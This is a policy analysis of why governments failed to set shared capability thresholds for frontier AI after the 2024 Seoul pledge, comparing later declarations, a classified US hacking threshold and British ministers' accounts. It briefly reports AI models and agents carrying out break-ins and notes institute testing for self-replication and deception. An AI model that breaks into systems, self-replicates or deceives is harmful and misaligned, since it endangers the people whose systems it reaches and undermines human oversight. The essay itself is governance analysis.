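The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. A day later, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Five of those nine countries had signed the Seoul pledge. The companies that signed included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Google, Meta and the United States did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

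Governments, companies and researchers committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, focused on hacking, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format, which could eventually make it easier to agree on thresholds because everyone would report test results in the same way. Developers also promised mechanisms for shutting down models, including during training and internal use. The Call for Control's request for testing before release does not cover those stages.

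The signatories also partly addressed the reporting gap by recognising the value of sharing "material precursor signals of serious harm" as well as incidents. A test result showing that a model could guide a novice to a pathogen might well count as such a signal. But "recognise the value" is soft wording, and the signatories left open whether they needed a new mechanism for sharing.

The signatories did not say how dangerous a model has to be before a developer must use its shutdown mechanism. The declaration requires strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, so each country still sets its own threshold. It isn't obvious which standards would apply in Britain, where ministers have rejected a frontier AI law. As governments had done before, the signatories credited the commitments companies made in Seoul with laying some of the groundwork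 but did not mention the ministers' pledge.

CeSIA, which had helped to organise the Global Call, complained that the declaration lacked means of enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The complaint is fair by the standard of the Global Call's demand for enforceable red lines. The declaration still improves on the 2025 Paris statement, which omitted weapons and loss of control.

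### Three texts compared

The Seoul pledge, the Global Call and the Call for Control all leave the red lines or thresholds for someone to define later, but they differ on almost everything else.

| | Seoul pledge, May 2024 | Global Call, September 2025 | Call for Control, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signed | Ministers of 27 countries, and the EU | Individuals and organisations; no national government | Leaders and ministers from 20 countries, and the Commission's president |
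| Who sets the line | Governments, with companies, civil society and academics | Governments, through negotiation informed by scientists | Not stated; possibly a new international institution |
| What the line measures | The level of risk without appropriate safeguards, and the capabilities behind it | Uses and behaviours of AI, with examples only | Capabilities, none of them named |
| What follows when a model crosses it | Not stated | A prohibition, with enforcement | A meeting of states |
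| Deadline | Proposals before the Paris summit of February 2025 | An agreement by the end of 2026 | None |

Governments took direct responsibility for identifying thresholds only in the first of these. In 2026 a different, smaller group of governments referred to capability thresholds as if someone else would supply them. That is a retreat, even though the later group expressed more alarm about the technology.

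On consequences, the movement is in the other direction, since the 2026 leaders at least wanted to meet. A ban like the one the Global Call's supporters want would matter more, but governments would need far more confidence in the measurement before they could agree to it. A requirement to meet could come first. If states had to meet whenever two independent evaluators reported that a model gave novices substantial help with a biological weapon, they would have a reason to define "substantial" and a real case to discuss.

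The Global Call sets the most demanding deadline, but the people behind it have the least power to meet it because they cannot negotiate for any state. The Call for Control sets no deadline, although the leaders behind it can negotiate.

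## Why governments agreed no shared thresholds

No government that signed the Seoul pledge appears to have explained publicly why nothing came of it, so this section relies on what officials did, a few parliamentary answers, and accounts from people who followed the summits closely. Governments had hoped only for a draft by February 2025, but they had none by then. Almost two years later, after a run of serious incidents and several new declarations, they still have no shared threshold. Some explanations fit only one of these two failures.

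### Nobody had the job

Twenty-seven governments and the EU planned to define thresholds together, but none of them had to call the first meeting, so each could wait for another to start. Five months before the deadline, Belfield (2024) pointed out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the summits had no permanent secretariat, because each host supplied its own. He treated the pledge as a key next step for the summits and suggested that a permanent secretariat could carry work forward between them and check that companies were keeping their promises. There is no sign that governments took up the idea before Paris.

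The best evidence for this explanation is a comparison of three promises from the same summit. The scientific report had a chair and a secretariat, and it arrived on time. Each company was responsible for its own safety framework, and 12 of the 20 eventually published one. Nobody was responsible for the thresholds, and nobody is known to have produced a draft. None of the three promises was legally binding, so a lack of legal force can't explain the different results. But three cases are not many, and the thresholds were also the hardest of the three tasks.

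This explanation doesn't account for why the ministers put no one in charge of defining thresholds when they had put someone in charge of the scientific report. They may have run out of time, or some of them may have preferred to leave the job unassigned. The explanation is also weaker for the period after the Paris summit, because any signatory could have offered to run a working group and none is known to have done so.

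### The host changed the subject

Each host supplied the staff and shaped the programme, so a pledge made at one summit depended on the next host's interest in it. At the Paris summit, France made safety part of one of five tracks. RUSI judged that the summit was about showing commitment to accelerating AI and adapting to "post-election political realities".

But France was open to international rules. Belfield records that Anne Bouverot, who ran the summit, had called for a World AI Organization to set binding standards for AI systems and their auditing. Belfield also expected countries with a particular interest in AI security to pursue it within the track on trust, as they were free to do.

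French priorities explain much of why the 2025 statement doesn't mention thresholds, but very little of what has happened since. France hosted again in Paris on 9 November 2026, and that meeting was entirely about safety and security. According to the declaration that the Dutch government published, the participants agreed on "the absolute necessity of implementing rigorous evaluation standards" and on the need for a clear and predictable regulatory framework, but they still set no level of risk or capability. There is also no sign that the Indian summit, which had a different host, produced a threshold.

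### Elections, new names and China's absence

The two governments that did most to promote AI safety in 2023 and 2024 lost power, Britain's in July 2024 and America's in January 2025. The new American vice president told the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about safety.

Both countries also soon renamed their AI institutes. Three days after the Paris summit closed, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which runs it, describes the institute's focus as emerging risks "with serious security implications", such as AI that helps people develop chemical and biological weapons. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new tasks included making voluntary testing agreements with companies, examining risks such as hacking and biological weapons, and guarding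 against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The international network of institutes has also dropped "safety" from its name, and appears in the November 2026 declaration as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

These changes are weaker evidence of lost interest than they seem, because both national institutes changed their names after the Seoul deadline had passed, and both kept working on weapons and hacking, where a threshold is probably most feasible. Only the American institute's instruction to resist foreign rules bears directly on shared thresholds, since a body with that task is an unlikely place to negotiate a common limit.

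Timing is a more serious problem for the political explanation. The Biden administration remained in office for almost eight months after signing the pledge. It helped launch the network of institutes in that time but is not known to have drafted a threshold. In Britain, the new Labour government at first promised binding rules. The elections therefore cannot explain why there was no draft by the end of 2024, although they explain much better why the United States has not pushed for a shared threshold since.

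Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a paper for the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House, that enforceable agreements are politically untenable at present for both leading powers, the United States and China. The United States can regulate its companies at home if it wants to, so it has no incentive to accept international constraints on them. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods. The two countries seemed to be moving further apart in July 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

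The United States and China can still agree on some things. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen in November that humans must stay involved in major military decisions, although neither side explained how this would work. Like the two countries' 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, the Shenzhen agreement doesn't require anyone to test a company's model.

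China's absence is a good explanation for the lack of a worldwide threshold, but it doesn't explain well why the Seoul countries have none of their own, because they chose to make the pledge without China. A limit that slowed only their companies could put them at a disadvantage, but working out where risk becomes severe would have done them very little harm, whatever China did.

### A secret American threshold

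Despite his hostility to AI regulation, President Trump ordered officials to set a threshold of their own in a June 2026 executive order on frontier models and cybersecurity. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the secretaries of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security were to develop a classified process for testing how good AI models are at hacking, and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* also lists the Commerce Department as taking part. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials, according to *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

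The consequences of crossing this threshold are mild. IAPS, an American think tank, describes a voluntary framework that lets developers have the government assess their models. The government can then use a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer shares it with other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. IAPS noted that the order left open how officials would decide which models are covered.

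Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials finished the framework by its 1 August deadline, but that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it. It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October, Conner (2026) could not establish which models the framework covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments (*The Many Open Questions*).

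The United States may therefore have a working capability threshold today. This would be the closest any Seoul signatory is known to have come to setting a national threshold, but it would not fulfil the pledge. It covers only hacking, which the ministers left out of their list of dangers at Seoul. Because it is secret, outsiders can't tell whether a model has crossed it, and the United States can't easily share it with 26 other countries, some of which may not even learn that it has been used. If the framework does restrict foreign governments' access, institutes such as Britain's could also find it harder to test the same models and reach their own view.

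### Nobody could measure the risk well enough

Governments are reluctant to agree to a threshold that no one can defend, and they will struggle to agree on one if they disagree about the facts, as there is evidence that they do. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for British MPs, reports continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. In November 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute warned of "significant limitations" in current safety methods and said there was no reliable proof that they would work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

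Wilkinson and colleagues add that governments depend on companies for much of their evidence. Most regulators lack the computing power or staff to test frontier models themselves, and they often cannot force a company to hand over its results. Britain gave its institute £100 million over its first two years, which is less than the major laboratories spend in a week, according to the paper.

But others have set thresholds despite the same uncertainty. Companies wrote capability thresholds, the EU chose a compute threshold, California put figures on severe harm, and the Trump administration ordered a threshold for hacking. Several of these are crude, and Anthropic found its own hard to apply, but the Seoul ministers had only hoped for proposals, which governments can criticise and revise. Even with better measurement, governments would still have had to decide how much risk to tolerate.

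Uncertainty is a bigger problem for shared thresholds than for national ones. A government can change a bad number in its own rules, but changing a shared number might need the consent of 27 countries and the EU. That is a sensible reason to move slowly, or to agree on provisional figures with an expiry date, but it doesn't explain why nobody is known to have circulated even a rough draft.

### Two British answers

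Responsibility within governments may have been too divided for anyone to agree to a threshold. The clearest evidence is from the UK, where the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was asked whether the government had a capability threshold that would trigger action. He answered on 14 January 2026 that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology left weapons risks, "including defining thresholds for harm in these domains", to four other departments.

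That answer does not establish whether any of the four departments has a classified threshold. The AI Security Institute, which tests the models, belongs to the technology department. Narayan described its role as research that helps other departments to act, so in effect it does not decide how much danger is too much.

On 3 February another minister gave the House of Lords a more confident account, according to the transcript from Westminster Brief (2026). The minister said the government had empowered the institute to carry out "onerous testing of frontier models against clear red lines", including self-replication and deception, and that the institute had run more than 30 such tests in the previous couple of months.

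The two statements don't strictly contradict each other. Self-replication and deception are not weapons, so the technology department could have its own lines for them without intruding on other departments' responsibilities. But "clear red lines" seems a generous description, because the government has not published them and outsiders don't know what test result would cross one. A red line is also supposed to rule something out, which the institute has no power to do. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that the institute is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when the institute and a company assess a model differently. The committee also listed the lack of power to restrict or halt deployment among the gaps in Britain's framework. The most likely inference is that the institute has a list of dangerous behaviours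 to test for and the minister called them red lines.

A split like this could easily obstruct an international agreement. The officials who attend AI summits know about models, but they work apart from those who know how terrorists try to make weapons. A delegation might have to consult four other departments before accepting a figure. Britain has had trouble settling even its domestic position. In October 2026 Breese described a government struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should address. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, has since created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair and where these decisions might be made.

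The American order shows that governments can overcome this problem, because it involves several departments but has one official designate the models. The EU has a single AI Office and still has no common threshold for severe risk, which suggests that solving the problem is not enough. There is no comparable evidence from the other 26 countries, so the British case may be unusual.

### A threshold obliges governments to act

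Without an announced threshold, ministers can decide each case as it comes. Suppose they announce that a model is too dangerous if it helps novices make a pathogen, and a company then reports that its new model can do this. The ministers have to restrict a valuable product or explain why they won't.

No official appears to have given this as a reason, so the explanation rests on inference. The pattern behind it is fairly consistent, though. Governments have taken or sought powers over dangerous models while avoiding any public rule about when they must use them:

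- The European Commission can recall a model, but has no published standard for doing so.
- The Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most powerful models without an agreed definition of "too dangerous".
- British ministers want the power to inspect AI companies, but oppose a frontier AI law.

Where governments have set thresholds in advance, little happens to a company that crosses one. In the EU, the company must assess risks and report to a regulator. In the United States, it may voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days. New York dropped its only real ban on deployment before the ban took effect.

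Ministers had reason to be wary of identifying thresholds even though the Seoul pledge attached no consequences to them, because they could hardly have expected that to last. Newspapers were already writing about "red lines" the day after the summit, and opposition politicians would have asked what the government intended to do about any model that crossed one.

A more difficult objection is that governments that distrusted the available tests would also keep their discretion and attach only mild consequences to a threshold. The American order is slight evidence against distrust as the explanation. Officials there were evidently willing to rely on tests of hacking ability, yet they kept the consequences voluntary and the details secret. That looks more like reluctance to be bound than doubt about measurement, though it could also reflect dislike of regulation or a wish to keep attackers from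 learning what the tests cover.

Discretion also has advantages. Developers can aim to stay just below a published numerical threshold, and a false alarm could force a government to block a harmless model. Wilkinson and colleagues nonetheless want governments to settle who decides in an AI emergency, with "pre-defined trigger conditions" and democratic accountability. Most governments have so far avoided such commitments.

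### Company frameworks eased the pressure

Ministers asked about severe risks could point to thresholds that companies had already written. Those thresholds may have made the governments' pledge look less urgent, or even redundant. When governments later listed Seoul's achievements, they repeatedly cited the companies' commitments and left out their own pledge, most recently in the November 2026 declaration.

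That shows which promise governments preferred to remember, but not that the companies' work caused them to stop work on shared thresholds. No known document records a minister making that decision. Company thresholds also hadn't seemed enough to the ministers at Seoul, who made their own pledge a day after the companies made theirs.

If the frameworks did ease the pressure on governments, it had returned by autumn 2026. On 16 September, after a summer of incidents involving AI agents, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other groups wrote to Senate leaders. They asked for a law to "empower the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards (ARI, 2026). The groups accepted that companies had made progress on voluntary agreements, but argued that these went only as far as the companies allowed. Several heads of AI companies were also asking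 for rules, but governments still agreed on no threshold. American policymakers and developers were still divided that week on how to address safety concerns without holding back innovation, according to White in *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers*.

### Ranking the explanations

The explanations overlap, and no single one covers both failures. The table ranks them by how well the evidence supports them.

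| Explanation | No draft by February 2025 | No shared threshold since | Documented or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nobody had the job | Strong | Moderate | The gap is documented; its effect is inferred |
| 2. Governments did not want to be bound to act | Moderate | Strong | Inferred |
| 3. Nobody could measure the risk well enough | Moderate | Moderate | The difficulty is documented; its effect is inferred |
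| 4. Politics changed, and China was outside | Weak | Strong for the US, weaker elsewhere | The changes are documented; their effect is partly inferred |
| 5. The host changed the subject | Moderate | Weak | The change is documented; its effect is partly inferred |
| 6. Company frameworks eased the pressure | Moderate | Weak | Inferred |
| 7. Responsibility was divided within governments | Unknown | Moderate for Britain, unknown elsewhere | The division is documented in Britain; its effect is inferred |

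The order of the top two explanations is debatable. The lack of anyone responsible for the task comes first because it is visible in the text of the pledge and fits the contrast with the scientific report. But governments sometimes leave a task unassigned because they would rather nobody completed it. If that happened at Seoul, reluctance to be bound should come first. Minutes of the negotiations might settle the question, but none are public.

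The difficulty of measuring risk ranks below both because it would explain a poor draft better than the lack of any draft. Divided responsibility might well deserve a higher place, but it ranks last mainly because the evidence for it is one government's answer, given eleven months after the deadline.

### Would a crisis produce agreement?

Wilkinson and colleagues are pessimistic about ordinary diplomacy. They argue that the main players' interests are so far apart that better summits cannot fix the problem, and that rapid progress "may only become possible" once inaction becomes too costly to ignore. A crisis could bring that about by concentrating authority, weakening vetoes and making coordination look necessary. They cite the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, which led to binding nuclear conventions, and the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to stricter rules for banks. They don't want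 a crisis or think one would guarantee good rules. How governments respond, they suggest, depends on:

- whether leaders present the event as a shared international problem
- whether somebody has accepted authority to act
- whether channels for coordination already exist
- whether the main players' incentives line up

The paper appeared in March 2026, and events in the following months partly tested it. The break-ins by OpenAI's models and agents came first. In late November, a cyberattack hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, and Burnham said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI.

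Governments responded quickly by diplomatic standards, producing the White House accord, the Call for Control and the Paris declaration between September and November. On 30 November, in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham set out four guardrails: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check developers' work; and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on this basis in 2027, and the AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami.

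None of the guardrails includes a threshold, so it is hard to say what would cross Burnham's line. The institute's standards might provide one. Britain will also need the United States and China, whose rivalry caused much of the deadlock. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on guardrails through the G20, but not without them.

The events of 2026 support about half of the argument. Alarming incidents did lead governments to sign documents, but these covered testing, reporting and transparency, not thresholds. A defender of the argument could reply that the incidents did too little damage to count as a crisis. That may be true, but it makes the argument very hard to test, because anyone can call an event too small after it fails to produce an agreement on thresholds.

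The historical cases also suggest that a crisis tends to produce the easiest agreements first. Within five months of Chernobyl, governments adopted conventions on reporting nuclear accidents and helping each other afterwards, but they did not adopt one on the safety of nuclear plants until 1994. Bank regulators went further after the financial crisis, raising the minimum common equity that banks must hold from 2% to 4.5% of their risk-weighted assets. They already had an international committee and an agreed ratio, so they only had to agree to change the number.

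Chatham House also observes in its summary of the research that crises activate existing mechanisms more often than they create new ones. Governments have no shared numerical threshold for AI that they could change after a crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore recommend writing treaty frameworks now, with agreed red lines included. If a serious attack came first, officials would have to choose a threshold from company frameworks, the tiers that companies report to the EU, and a secret American standard for hacking.
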